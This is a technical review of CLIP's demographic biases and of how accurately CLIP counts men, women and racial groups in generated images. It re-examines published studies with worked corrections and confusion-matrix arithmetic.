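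In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for gender bias in the 384 attention heads of a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B. They used 25,416 FACET pictures of people in 42 occupations. For each occupation, they checked whether a head's average contribution was especially close to one of the texts for gender. They selected four heads and replaced each one's contribution with its average over all pictures, which removes what the head adds about a particular picture.

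The effect on photographs of doctors was large. The table shows how often CLIP labelled them "doctor" or "nurse", in percent.

| People in the photographs | "Doctor" before | "Doctor" after | "Nurse" before | "Nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 37.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 36.7 |
| Women | 13.4 | 29.6 | 78.2 | 55.3 |

A single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the improvement for doctors. But accuracy on photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 points, because CLIP had been getting some of them right by labelling women in medical settings as nurses.

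Across occupations, the change was small. Cramér's V, which here measures how strongly the assigned labels depended on gender (0 is no relation, 1 is a complete one), fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. Changing four random heads in the same layers left the average V at 0.381.

This comparison somewhat favours the selected heads because Yasser and colleagues tuned the selection thresholds on the same pictures used for the final result. They tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy. The random heads were not tuned this way. The researchers reply that the thresholds only choose among heads already ranked by their similarity to gender texts. A test on new pictures would show how much of the small overall improvement is real.

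The same procedure hardly worked for age. Changing three heads lowered V from 0.224 to 0.222 but slightly increased the bias for guards, the occupation with the most age bias. Age may be spread across more of the network, or the procedure may be poor at finding it. Yasser and colleagues present their work as diagnosis and warn that switching off a head can move a bias from one group to another.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) combines the two approaches. It first locates the attention heads that carry an unwanted attribute, then applies projection only to those heads. This worked better than earlier methods that projected the whole embedding.

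### Whether CLIP's bias carries over to later tasks

Developers often build CLIP into larger systems, such as those that caption pictures or answer questions about them. If CLIP's bias carried over directly, choosing or making a less biased CLIP would make these systems less biased too.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked for this link by comparing OpenCLIP models that already differed in their biases, without debiasing any. They first asked whether a model that is less biased on a whole set of pictures is also less biased on parts of it. For 29 models, they measured how unequally each found the right captions for pictures of men and women, on the whole set and then on five groups of similar pictures.

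The table shows the rank correlation between a model's gender bias on all the pictures and its bias on each group.

| Group of pictures | Correlation with overall bias |
|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

Only the correlation for watermarked photographs was statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Some of this disagreement could be noise, since a group could have as few as 100 of the 4,614 pictures. Still, a researcher who uses a general benchmark to choose the least biased CLIP model can't assume that it will also be the least biased on pictures of people at work.

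For the second part, Ramos and colleagues connected each of ten CLIP models of similar general accuracy to the same language model, training only a small network between the two. They then calculated 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the resulting systems, using several measures of bias and several attributes such as gender and skin tone. Some measures compared accuracy between groups, and others captured associations between groups and particular words. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, between CLIP's bias on ethnicity and the resulting systems' bias on skin tone.

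No measure of CLIP's bias reliably predicted later bias in the study. But with only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that training makes the systems more alike because all of them have to adapt to the same language model. After training, the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. The increase fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the remaining differences are too small to affect bias.

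The retrieval study by Ghate and colleagues found strong correlations, but it used CLIP's embeddings without further training, as most measurements of generated images do.

### Debiased CLIP as a measure of diversity

No published study seems to have tested a debiased CLIP as a measure of diversity in generated images. Studies usually evaluate debiased models on other tasks. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), for example, measures how balanced search results are on FairFace. *LightFair* (2025) debiases the text encoders of image generators but scores the resulting images with an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14.

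Removing gender completely from the embeddings would make them useless for counting men and women. In the two-dimensional example, the pictures of the male and female doctor end up in the same place, and nothing remains of the embedding of the text "a photo of a man". *SANER* (2024) found a similar loss in Stable Diffusion, which drew men for the prompt "A photo of a female doctor" when it used text embeddings from a CLIP model debiased by projection. Partial removal would leave the two pictures on opposite sides, so a gender counter might still work, but the differences it relies on would be smaller.

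Measures of variety would have a similar problem. If pictures of male and female doctors have the same embedding, a set with equal numbers of both will score as no more varied than a set with only men.

Debiasing could be more useful for CLIPScore, where it could stop a generator from scoring higher by drawing more men. It would need to change only texts that don't mention gender. *SANER*'s method comes close, since it made generated pictures more balanced for neutral prompts and kept the gender that other prompts specified.

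A gender counter needs the opposite correction, one that keeps the information about gender and removes the influence of ties, tools and other objects that CLIP associates with men or women. Projection could in principle subtract a "tie" direction instead of a gender direction, but a researcher would have to know which objects cause the errors and check the corrected labels against labels assigned by people.

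## Counting men and women in generated images with CLIP

CLIP is a common tool for counting men and women in generated images, but most studies use something else. Wan and colleagues found eight studies that used CLIP's zero-shot labels and three that compared the CLIP embeddings of generated images with those of reference images whose gender, race or other characteristics were known. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) lists 20 studies and names CLIP as the tool in three. Most of the others used face classifiers, human labels or models that answer questions about images.

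Researchers still use CLIP this way. Smith and colleagues give it as their example of a labelling tool for automated audits. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) describes counting with a classifier, often CLIP, as common practice, with people checking some of the labels.

Wu and colleagues point out that CLIP usually labels the whole picture, while a face classifier uses only the face. CLIP can therefore label someone whose face is hidden, but clothes, tools and the background can also affect the label.

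### A test against human labels

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, compared CLIP's count of men and women with a human count. They used Stable Diffusion to generate about 2,000 faces from four prompts, each beginning "A photo with the face of" and ending with a neutral phrase such as "an individual". Four people labelled each face as female, male or unidentifiable, and the researchers took the majority label. All four people agreed on 99% of the faces. The researchers discarded the unidentifiable faces, which made up about 1%.

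CLIP ViT-B/32 then labelled the remaining faces with the texts "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male". Teo and colleagues estimated its recall on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs with gender labels. Recall was 0.998 for women and 0.975 for men, so CLIP labelled 2.5% of the men as women.

These two numbers are enough to predict CLIP's count. By the human labels, 18.6% of the faces for "an individual" were women. In 1,000 such faces there would be 186 women and 814 men. CLIP would correctly label about 186 women and mislabel about 20 men, for a measured share of 20.6%. With *p* for the true share of women, *m* for the measured share, and *r* for recall, the general formula is:

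$$m=p\,r_{\text{women}}+(1-p)(1-r_{\text{men}})=0.998\,p+0.025\,(1-p)$$

CLIP's actual count was 20.3%, close to the prediction. The table shows the share of women for all four prompts, in percent.

| End of prompt | Human labels | CLIP's count | Predicted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| "one person" | 22.6 | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| "a human being" | 26.2 | 27.7 | 28.0 |
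| "a person" | 54.8 | 55.6 | 55.8 |

CLIP overestimated the share of women for every prompt. For the first three prompts, this made the images look more balanced than they were. With "an individual", the parity gap was 0.297 by CLIP's count and 0.314 by the human labels. With "a person", women were the majority, so the overestimate increased the gap from 0.048 to 0.056.

Teo and colleagues report an error of 9.14% for "an individual", which is the difference of 1.7 percentage points divided by the true share of women. Dividing by the share of men would give 2.1%. The larger figure is correct, but it makes the error seem larger than its effect on the parity gap, which CLIP underestimated by about 5%.

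CLIP was also more accurate here than classifiers trained specifically to recognise gender. In faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator that doesn't use prompts, people counted 64.2% women and CLIP counted 65.3%. A ResNet-18 classifier, trained on celebrity photographs and about 97% accurate on average, counted 61.0%. Its recall was lower for women (0.947) than for men (0.983), and there were more women in the images, so most of its mistakes were women counted as men.

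### Why the error grows with the imbalance

Subtracting the true share from the predicted count gives CLIP's error:

$$m-p=0.025-0.027\,p$$

As the share of women falls, CLIP has more men to mislabel as women, and these mistakes are added to a smaller number of actual women. The next table, calculated with the formula, shows how quickly this distorts the count.

| True share of women | CLIP's count | Error relative to true share |
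|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.2% | 2% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 22% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 47% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 247% |

This is a problem for studies of occupations, because generators draw almost no women for some of them. If a generator drew no women at all, CLIP would still label 2.5% of the images as women. If a method raised the true share of women from 1% to 5%, a fivefold increase, the share measured with CLIP would only about double.

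The error is much smaller when men are the minority. In a set with 90% women, CLIP would count 90.1%, because it rarely mislabels women. The error is zero at about 93% women, where the few women labeled as men offset the few men labeled as women.

When a classifier is equally accurate on both groups, its errors cancel out in a balanced set but move the measured share of an unbalanced set towards one half, whichever group is larger. Teo and colleagues demonstrated this by drawing celebrity photographs in fixed proportions and treating them as the output of a generator. Their ResNet-18 classifier recognised both black hair and other hair about 88% of the time. When half the people had black hair, it classified 50.0% as black-haired. When 90% did, it classified only 80.3% as black-haired.

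### Correcting the count

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction, which Teo and colleagues call classifier error-aware measurement, or CLEAM:

$$p=\frac{m-(1-r_{\text{men}})}{r_{\text{women}}+r_{\text{men}}-1}=\frac{m-0.025}{0.973}$$

For "an individual", this is (0.203 − 0.025) / 0.973, or 0.183, but the study reports 0.187. Rounding error is too small to explain the difference, but a recall of 0.980 for men instead of 0.975 would reproduce three of the four published corrections.

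| End of prompt | Human labels | Corrected with the published recalls | Correction reported in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6 | 18.3 | 18.7 |
| "one person" | 22.6 | 22.2 | 23.0 |
| "a human being" | 26.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| "a person" | 54.8 | 54.6 | 54.8 |

Both versions were within half a percentage point of the human labels for every prompt, while CLIP's own count was off by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The correction works well on these faces, but it doesn't relabel any picture, so a researcher can't use it to find which of the "women" are mislabelled men.

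The correction can also produce impossible results. If CLIP labels 1% of a set as women, the formula gives a share of −1.5%. A negative share can arise by chance in a small set, or because CLIP makes fewer mistakes on the pictures than the formula assumes. It is best read as meaning that the set contains very few women, possibly none.

### What the correction assumes

The correction depends on accurate recall figures, which came from photographs of celebrities rather than generated faces. Teo and colleagues also measured recall on the generated faces and found 0.99 to 1.00 for women and 0.97 to 0.98 for men, depending on the prompt. The celebrity photographs were a good substitute in this case, probably because both sets consist mainly of clear faces. The researchers warn that the correction could be inaccurate if the two sets of images differ too much.

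Pictures of people at work are harder to correct for, because the formula uses one recall for all women and another for all men, but CLIP's recall may vary with what else is in the picture. Suppose it recognises 99.8% of women in portraits but only 80% of women in hard hats, because it associates hard hats with men. In a set of builders with 20% women, it would count 18% as women (80% of the women plus the 2.5% of men it mistakes for women). The correction based on portraits would lower this to 15.9%, doubling the error from about two percentage points to four.

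A researcher can avoid this by having people label a sample of the pictures under study, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If CLIP mislabelled 5 of 200 men, its error rate in the sample would be 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. When few of the pictures show women, this uncertainty can be larger than the error the correction is meant to remove.

Teo and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for each corrected share. For "an individual", it runs from 18.2% to 19.2%. They base the interval on the variation between 30 random batches of 400 pictures and treat the recall figures as exact. The batches also came from the same small collection, so many pictures appeared in several of them. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty about what Stable Diffusion would draw in general.

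### When the error matters

If the 2,000 faces were divided evenly between the prompts, each had about 500. A random sample of that size with 18.6% women has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. With 100 pictures, a common size for a quick test, the margin is 7.6 points. CLIP's error of 1.7 points on clear faces is smaller than either. More pictures reduce the sampling error but not CLIP's error, so correcting CLIP's error matters most in large studies.

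The error is also small compared with some of the effects researchers look for. Changing "one person" to "a person" in the prompt raised the share of women from 22.6% to 54.8% according to human labels, a rise of 32.2 points. CLIP's count rose by 31.5 points.

For comparisons between two generators, or between two versions of one generator, most of the error cancels. Writing the formula for each set and subtracting gives:

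$$m_2-m_1=(r_{\text{women}}+r_{\text{men}}-1)(p_2-p_1)=0.973\,(p_2-p_1)$$

CLIP would therefore underestimate the change by only 2.7%, as long as its recalls are the same for both sets. This weakens Teo and colleagues' argument that earlier reports of fairer generators are in doubt because some of the reported improvements were smaller than the measurement error. For example, one method improved the gender balance by 2.35%, while the smallest error in their main test of purpose-trained classifiers was 4.98%. But the 4.98% is an error in the share itself, and the error in the improvement is much smaller if the same classifier measured the pictures before and after.

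Their own re-evaluation of that method, importance weighting, supports this. It trains a generator to give more weight to examples that resemble a balanced dataset. In the uncorrected counts by a ResNet-18, the share of women fell from 72.7% to 68.0%, an improvement of 4.7 points. After correction, it fell from 73.8% to 69.0%, an improvement of 4.8 points, and Teo and colleagues conclude that the method does work. The correction made more difference for black hair, which the classifier recognised less well, raising the improvement from 1.3 points to 1.8.

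The cancellation depends on CLIP's recall being the same before and after a method is applied. A method that changes the gender balance may also change clothes, poses or picture quality, which can change CLIP's recall. In that case, a corrected count needs a separate recall estimate for each set of images.

### CLIP and DeepFace on pictures of doctors

Pictures of whole scenes produced a much larger disagreement than the portraits. In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) studied which words in a prompt make Stable Diffusion draw men or women. They replaced one word at a time with alternatives suggested by a language model and used CLIP to count the men and women in the resulting pictures. Because CLIP had also helped steer the generator, they checked whether its counts were biased.

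In their first check, on 162,770 celebrity photographs, CLIP's recall was 1.00 for women and 0.96 for men, similar to the figures in the study of portraits. In their second check, they compared CLIP with DeepFace, a face-analysis program, on pictures generated from the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital" and variations on it. An object detector cut out each person, and both programs then labelled the 140 cut-outs.

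Lin and colleagues report CLIP's precision and recall with DeepFace's labels as the reference. The underlying counts follow from these figures:

| | DeepFace: woman | DeepFace: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP: woman** | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| **CLIP: man** | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| **Total** | 13 | 127 | 140 |

The two programs agreed on 118 of the 140 people, or 84%. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP is consistent with other classifiers and "largely unbiased", and that the bias they observed came from the image generator.

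The table doesn't support that conclusion. A program that labelled everybody a man would agree with DeepFace on 127 people, or 91%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.45. In 21 of the 22 disagreements, CLIP labelled the person a woman and DeepFace labelled them a man. As a result, women make up 24% of the people by CLIP's count and 9% by DeepFace's, and the parity gap is 0.26 with CLIP and 0.41 with DeepFace.

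Neither program's labels are ground truth, so the comparison can't show which count is closer to the true number. If DeepFace's count of 13 women was correct and CLIP had the same recall as on celebrity photographs, CLIP would have labelled about 18 people as women, not 33. If CLIP had that recall and its count is the more reliable one, there were about 29 women, and DeepFace missed more than half of them. At least one of the programs must have been much less accurate on these cut-outs than CLIP was on the celebrity photographs.

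Both the face-analysis program and CLIP could plausibly fail here. Surgical masks and caps can hide the features that the program relies on, and cut-outs of people in the background may be small or blurred. CLIP links nursing with women, so it may also associate parts of a hospital scene with them. Having people label the 140 cut-outs would have taken little work and shown how accurate each method was.

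The main finding about doctors holds despite the disagreement, because both programs labelled at least three quarters of the people as men. The generator therefore drew mostly men, but how strongly it favoured them remains uncertain.

Some of the study's results for single words are less secure. CLIP counted women in 16% of the pictures for the original prompt and in 53% when other words replaced "doctor". When other words replaced "hospital", the share fell to zero. Lin and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the word "hospital" slightly biases the generator toward women. But if CLIP tends to label people in hospitals as women, removing the hospital would lower its count even if the generator drew the same people.

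The samples were also small. The shares for the changed prompts are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 pictures per prompt. A single mislabelled person would then have changed a share by almost seven percentage points.

### Clear faces and ambiguous ones

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports the best recent figure for CLIP on generated faces, 99.9% accuracy on gender. This result and the recalls of 0.97 to 1.00 in the study of portraits are good evidence that CLIP is nearly always right when a generated face looks clearly male or female.

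Both tests mostly left out the difficult pictures. The prompts in the 2026 study named a gender, which tends to produce clear examples, and Teo and colleagues removed the faces that people could not classify before calculating CLIP's accuracy. The figures also apply only to the versions of CLIP tested. The *DataComp* model that often mislabelled Black men would need a different correction for each racial group.

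With two labels, CLIP has to classify an ambiguous face as male or female. Teo and colleagues found that their classifiers labelled the discarded faces more or less at random, with low confidence. Random labels move the measured share of women towards one half. If 10% of the faces in a set were ambiguous and the rest were 18.6% women, an otherwise perfect classifier would measure 21.7% women. In their set only 1% were ambiguous, which would add 0.3 percentage points.

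Attempts to balance gender in generated images can produce more ambiguous faces. Gaintseva and colleagues describe this problem with a simple method that adds a "male" or "female" signal during generation. If the image already contains a signal for the other gender, the result can be a mixture of the two, so their own method removes the existing signal first. Counting with only two labels could make such mixtures look like better balance, even if the number of recognisable women had not changed.

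A binary count also leaves out people who are neither men nor women, and Wan and colleagues cite the objection that current classifiers don't represent transgender people. Human labels don't fully solve this, because the labellers in the study of portraits could only choose between "female", "male" and "unidentifiable". Their near-unanimous agreement shows that they used the same visual conventions for the two categories.

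Wu and colleagues describe an alternative measure with a third class, "no preference". Wan and colleagues describe another that detects items of clothing, such as trousers, instead of assigning a gender. It compares the clothing a generator draws for "a woman", "a man" and "a person", so it can reveal stereotypes, but it can't give the share of women in a set of images.

The markedness tests showed that CLIP can give the label "a photo of a person" to men and women at different rates. Adding it to the two labels to catch ambiguous faces, and then discarding the pictures that receive it, could therefore skew the count. It is safer to keep only the two labels and have people check the pictures for which CLIP gives both similar probabilities.

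## Counting racial groups in generated images with CLIP

CLIP's labels for race are much less reliable than its labels for gender. In one recent evaluation, CLIP recognised only 26% of the White people in one generator's pictures and 5% in another's. As a result, it measured a 65% improvement in racial balance as 35%. However, a test from the same year that used different labels, prompts and pictures found CLIP more than 95% accurate on race.

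### A check against human labels

Gaintseva and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 to measure how well EquiSteer, their method for balancing the people a generator draws, worked on several attributes. They then checked CLIP's labels in three steps:

1. Two people from their lab labelled 600 pictures of eight professions, made by the generators SDXL and SANA with and without EquiSteer. For the 200 pictures used to test race, they chose "White", "Black", "Asian", "Indian", "Latino" or "uncertain". They didn't know which pictures EquiSteer had changed or how CLIP had labelled them.
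2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures, labelled the same pictures with the same options.
3. GPT-4o then labelled about 1,600 pictures per generator for each attribute, and the researchers compared these labels with CLIP's.

The table shows how often the labels for race agreed on the smaller set.

| Comparison | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 78.7% | 80.0% |
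| GPT-4o with each person | 95% and 83% | 95% and 86% |
| CLIP with each person | 54% and 53% | 48% and 55% |

CLIP's gender labels matched each person's labels on 97% to 100% of the pictures from the same generators, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain its errors on race.

On the larger set, with GPT-4o's labels as the reference, CLIP's recall for White people was 0.26 on SDXL and 0.05 on SANA. CLIP often labelled them Latino or Asian.

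### How the errors hid an imbalance

According to the two people, 68% of SDXL's pictures showed White people before the researchers applied EquiSteer. With a recall of 0.26, CLIP would correctly label about 18% of all pictures as White (0.68 × 0.26). The target for five equal groups is 20%, so the White share would look close to the target when it was actually more than three times as high.

CLIP still measures some imbalance because it counts the mislabelled White people in other groups. Suppose it labels 50% of White people as Latino and 24% as Asian, and labels everyone else correctly. The table applies these made-up rates to the percentage shares that the two people found in SDXL's pictures.

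| Group | Before, people | Before, CLIP | After, people | After, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 32 | 32 |
| Asian | 3 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| Indian | 8 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Latino | 18 | 52 | 9 | 17 |
| **Parity gap** | **0.192** | **0.128** | **0.063** | **0.077** |

The parity gap falls by 67% when people label the images but by only 40% when CLIP labels them. Most of CLIP's error is in the images made before EquiSteer was applied, which contained far more White people for CLIP to mislabel.

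The real measurements on the larger set follow the same pattern:

| Generator | Labels from | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | CLIP | 0.145 | 0.095 | 35% |
| SDXL | GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.085 | 65% |
| SANA | CLIP | 0.216 | 0.127 | 41% |
| SANA | GPT-4o | 0.286 | 0.117 | 59% |

### When CLIP would exaggerate an improvement

Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that their CLIP results are conservative for every attribute with more than two categories. That is plausible for generators whose images initially show mostly White people, but it isn't a general rule.

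Suppose a generator draws only Asian people for some prompt, and a mitigation method changes the mix to 50% White, 20% Black, 20% Indian, 5% Asian and 5% Latino. The true parity gap falls from 0.32 to 0.12, a reduction of 63%. If CLIP labels 26% of the White people correctly and the rest as Asian or Latino in equal numbers, it counts 13% White, 23.5% Asian and 23.5% Latino. The measured gap is then 0.028, a reduction of 91%, so the set appears nearly balanced even though half the people in it are White.

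The check shows that CLIP understated the improvement in the pictures it covered, but the study's main result for race could still be too low or too high. In that result, CLIP measured a 76% reduction in the gap on SDXL, from 0.172 to 0.042, compared with 35% in the check. Sample size explains only part of this difference. The main result used 1,000 pictures per profession and the check used 100, and small samples look less balanced by chance. If the researchers calculated the gap for each profession and then averaged, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.03 with 100 pictures and 0.01 with 1,000. The pictures themselves probably differed too, because the reduction for gender, which CLIP labels well, was also smaller in the check (40%) than in the main result (80%).

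### How reliable the reference labels are

GPT-4o's labels have weaknesses too. The researchers left out every picture it labelled uncertain, which reduced the sets for race by about a fifth, to 1,287 and 1,291 pictures. If the racial mix of the excluded pictures differed from that of the rest, including them would change the shares. For example, a White share of 80% among the labelled pictures would be only 64% of the whole set if none of the excluded pictures showed a White person.

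GPT-4o's labels also matched one of the two people's labels more closely than the other's, so they may reflect one person's idea of the boundary between "White" and "Latino". Two people from a single lab are weak evidence of how viewers in general would perceive a face.

These problems affect the exact size of the gaps more than the conclusion about CLIP, which disagreed with both people on about half the pictures. The human labels also confirm that EquiSteer reduced the gap, by 67% on SDXL and 78% on SANA, but there are too few labels to measure the remaining imbalance. Each figure comes from 50 pictures, and in a sample of that size a perfectly balanced generator would have an average gap of about 0.045, which is close to the 0.044 that the two people found on SANA after mitigation.

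### Age and body type

CLIP also had trouble classifying age (young, middle-aged or elderly) and body type (slim, average build or heavy). The table shows its lowest recall in each test, with GPT-4o's labels as the reference, and the reduction in the parity gap measured with each model.

| Attribute and generator | CLIP's lowest recall | Reduction, CLIP | Reduction, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, SDXL | 0.50 (young) | 41% | 72% |
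| Age, SANA | 0.51 (young) | 76% | 74% |
| Body type, SDXL | 0.45 (slim) | 39% | 62% |
| Body type, SANA | 0.54 (average build) | 27% | 43% |

CLIP slightly overstated the improvement for age on SANA, which contradicts the paper's statement that the reduction measured with GPT-4o was equal or larger in every case.

The errors also differed from those for race, where CLIP understated the imbalance before mitigation. For age on SDXL, CLIP's gap before mitigation was close to GPT-4o's (0.274 against 0.263), but its gap afterwards was more than twice GPT-4o's (0.160 against 0.074), so CLIP missed some of the improvement in balance. This evidence is weaker than that for race because nobody labelled age or body type by eye to check GPT-4o.

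### Why other tests found higher accuracy

The high figure comes from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (October 2026), which tested CLIP on faces cropped from images generated by FLUX.1-Dev and SD3.5-Large. The prompts described groups such as three Black women. CLIP was 95.3% accurate, almost as accurate as the FairFace classifier (95.7%) and more accurate than DeepFace (87.7%).

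In April, the same researchers had reported a lower figure in *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026), where they classified faces cropped from FLUX portraits using six racial labels. CLIP was 84.8% accurate, compared with 92.8% for FairFace and 88.4% for DeepFace. All three classified gender well, and CLIP made no gender errors.

| Pictures | Racial labels | Race named in the prompt | Reference | CLIP's agreement |
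|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, scenes with professions | 5 | In none | GPT-4o | 59.5% |
| SANA, scenes with professions | 5 | In none | GPT-4o | 45.7% |
| FLUX, cut-out faces | 6 | In all | Prompt | 84.8% |
| FLUX and SD3.5, cut-out faces | 4 | In all | Prompt | 95.3% |

No study has changed these conditions one at a time, but the published figures allow some partial tests.

The best-supported explanation is that the prompt named the race, which probably makes a generator draw more typical faces. In a separate experiment without EquiSteer, Gaintseva and colleagues gave SDXL prompts such as "A photo of a Black doctor". The pictures matched the requested race 89.0% of the time, averaged across the five groups, apparently judged by the same CLIP labels as in their other tests on race. Even if every picture of the other four groups matched, at least 45% of the pictures requested as White must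 have matched too. CLIP's recall for White people was only 26% when the prompt left race open. However, the 45% figure takes the person's race from the prompt, while the 26% figure takes it from GPT-4o.

Such faces are also easier for other classifiers to label. In the October study, the labels from CLIP, FairFace and DeepFace agreed almost perfectly, with pairwise Cohen's kappa values of at least 0.85. Kappa was only 0.37 to 0.45 when Onoda and colleagues compared CLIP, FairFace and a vision-language model on pictures from occupation prompts that didn't name a race. Their label list also included "Latino", which may explain part of the difference.

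The choice of labels may matter a great deal, as in OpenAI's 2021 audit. Sambandham and Schön stopped using "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" after seeing that FairFace often labelled those faces Indian. If CLIP was as accurate on the other four groups in April as in October, it must have been about 64% accurate on the two dropped groups.

CLIP could also have given White faces the dropped labels instead of "White". If the groups are equal in size, 95.3% overall accuracy across four groups means that recall for White faces is at least 81%, but with 84.8% across six groups it could have been as low as 9%. The average alone therefore can't show whether CLIP recognised White people well in April.

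Results on real photographs suggest that when CLIP mislabels a White face, it most often labels it "Latino". In Onoda and colleagues' test on FairFace, CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. If "White" was its second choice for all 212, removing "Latino" from the list would raise recall for White faces from 0.52 to 0.94. Nobody has yet tried this on the SDXL and SANA pictures.

Using a shorter list of labels doesn't solve the counting problem, because a generator may still draw people from the missing groups. In the EquiSteer evaluation, the two human raters labelled 18% of SDXL's original pictures Latino. With four labels, CLIP would have to assign those people to another group, and the 95.3% figure doesn't cover these cases.

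CLIP's recall for White people was lower on SANA's images than on SDXL's, even though the professions, prompts and labels were the same. Recall therefore depends on the generator, but the study doesn't show which feature of SANA's images caused the extra errors.

Both tests that found high accuracy used cut-out faces. Gaintseva and colleagues do not mention cutting out faces, and their labels named the profession as well as the race. Clothes and backgrounds may therefore have influenced their result, but nobody has compared CLIP's labels for the same generated people with and without their surroundings.

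The markedness and hypodescent tests suggest that CLIP links images of White people only weakly to the word "White", treating it more like a default than a visible trait. This could explain why recall was lowest for White people with both generators, but neither test used pictures like these.

### An early decision not to use CLIP for skin colour

By 2022, some researchers had already decided against using CLIP to count racial groups. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether phrases such as "irrespective of their gender" made three early generators draw more varied people. For some of the professions and objects in the test, three people labelled each picture, and the majority decided the label.

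CLIP agreed with the human labels on 78% to 85% of the pictures for gender and on 67% to 78% for skin colour, which had only two categories, light and dark. Bansal and colleagues kept CLIP for gender but used human labels for skin colour.

Even 78% is a poor result on images this uniform. For the plain prompts about police officers and doctors, human labellers put everyone of the same profession in the same skin colour group, across all three generators. A rule that gave each profession one fixed label would therefore have matched the human labels every time.

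CLIP now agrees with people almost perfectly on gender in images from SDXL and SANA, partly because newer generators produce clearer images of people. Its agreement with people on race is still only about 50%. Five racial categories are harder to tell apart than two skin colours, so we can't tell from these figures whether CLIP has improved at identifying skin colour.

### Correcting a count of several groups

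The correction for counts of men and women can be extended to any number of groups. It requires the whole confusion matrix, because a mislabelled White person may end up in any of four other groups. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the true share of group *i*, and *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the fraction of that group that CLIP gives label *j*, the measured share of label *j* is:

$$m_j=\sum_i p_i\,c_{ij}$$

Five groups give five equations with five unknown shares. In matrix form, with *C* for the confusion matrix, the solution is:

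$$p=(C^{\mathsf T})^{-1}m$$

In the SDXL example, CLIP measured 17.7% White, 52% Latino and 19.3% Asian before mitigation. Because the example assumes that CLIP labels only White people wrongly, the equations can be solved one after another:

1. CLIP recognises 26% of White people, so their true share is 17.7 / 0.26, or 68%.
2. Half of them received the label "Latino". Subtracting these 34 points from 52% leaves 18% Latino.
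3. Another 24% of them received the label "Asian". Subtracting these 16.3 points from 19.3% leaves 3% Asian.

This recovers the original shares exactly only because the example uses the exact confusion matrix. When recall is very low, small errors in the matrix or the count can make the result very inaccurate.

The problem is easiest to see with two groups, White and everyone else, where the correction is the same as for men and women. It divides by *r* − *f*, where *r* is the recall for White people and *f* is the fraction of other people whom CLIP labels White, so it divides by nearly zero when *r* is close to *f*. The next table assumes a true White share of 68% and an invented *f* of 0.02, and shows the effect of estimating recall one percentage point too high or too low. The last column gives the margin of error that comes from sampling 800 pictures, even if the researcher knows *r*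 and *f* exactly.

| True recall | CLIP's count | Corrected, recall estimated too low | Corrected, recall estimated too high | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 61.8% | 68.8% | 67.2% | ±4 points |
| 0.26 | 18.3% | 71.0% | 65.3% | ±11 points |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 102% | 51% | ±45 points |

The correction is rough but useful at SDXL's recall, and nearly useless at SANA's. A researcher would do better to have people label 100 of the pictures, which would give the White share to within about 9 points.

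The correction can work even when recall is low. If CLIP labelled every White person Latino and every Latino person Asian, and used neither label for anyone else, a researcher could still recover both shares from the labels. The correction fails when CLIP labels one group in similar proportions to another group or a mixture of groups. For example, if CLIP labels 95% of White people Latino or Asian, its label counts for 100 White people are almost the same as for a mixture of Latino and Asian people.

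The confusion matrix also has to come from images similar to those being measured. Correcting SANA's measured White share of 3.3% with CLIP's recall on FairFace photographs (0.52) would give 6.4%, but the two people found 66%. Even a matrix from the same generator may stop being valid after mitigation, because a method that strengthens racial features can also make them easier for CLIP to recognise.

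### Training a generator on CLIP's race labels

CLIP's errors could do more harm if its labels also guide a generator's training. Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw a wider range of people, using CLIP's probabilities for five racial groups as the reward. They chose CLIP partly because a face detector may find no face in the training pictures, which were generated in 10 steps instead of the 28 used for testing.

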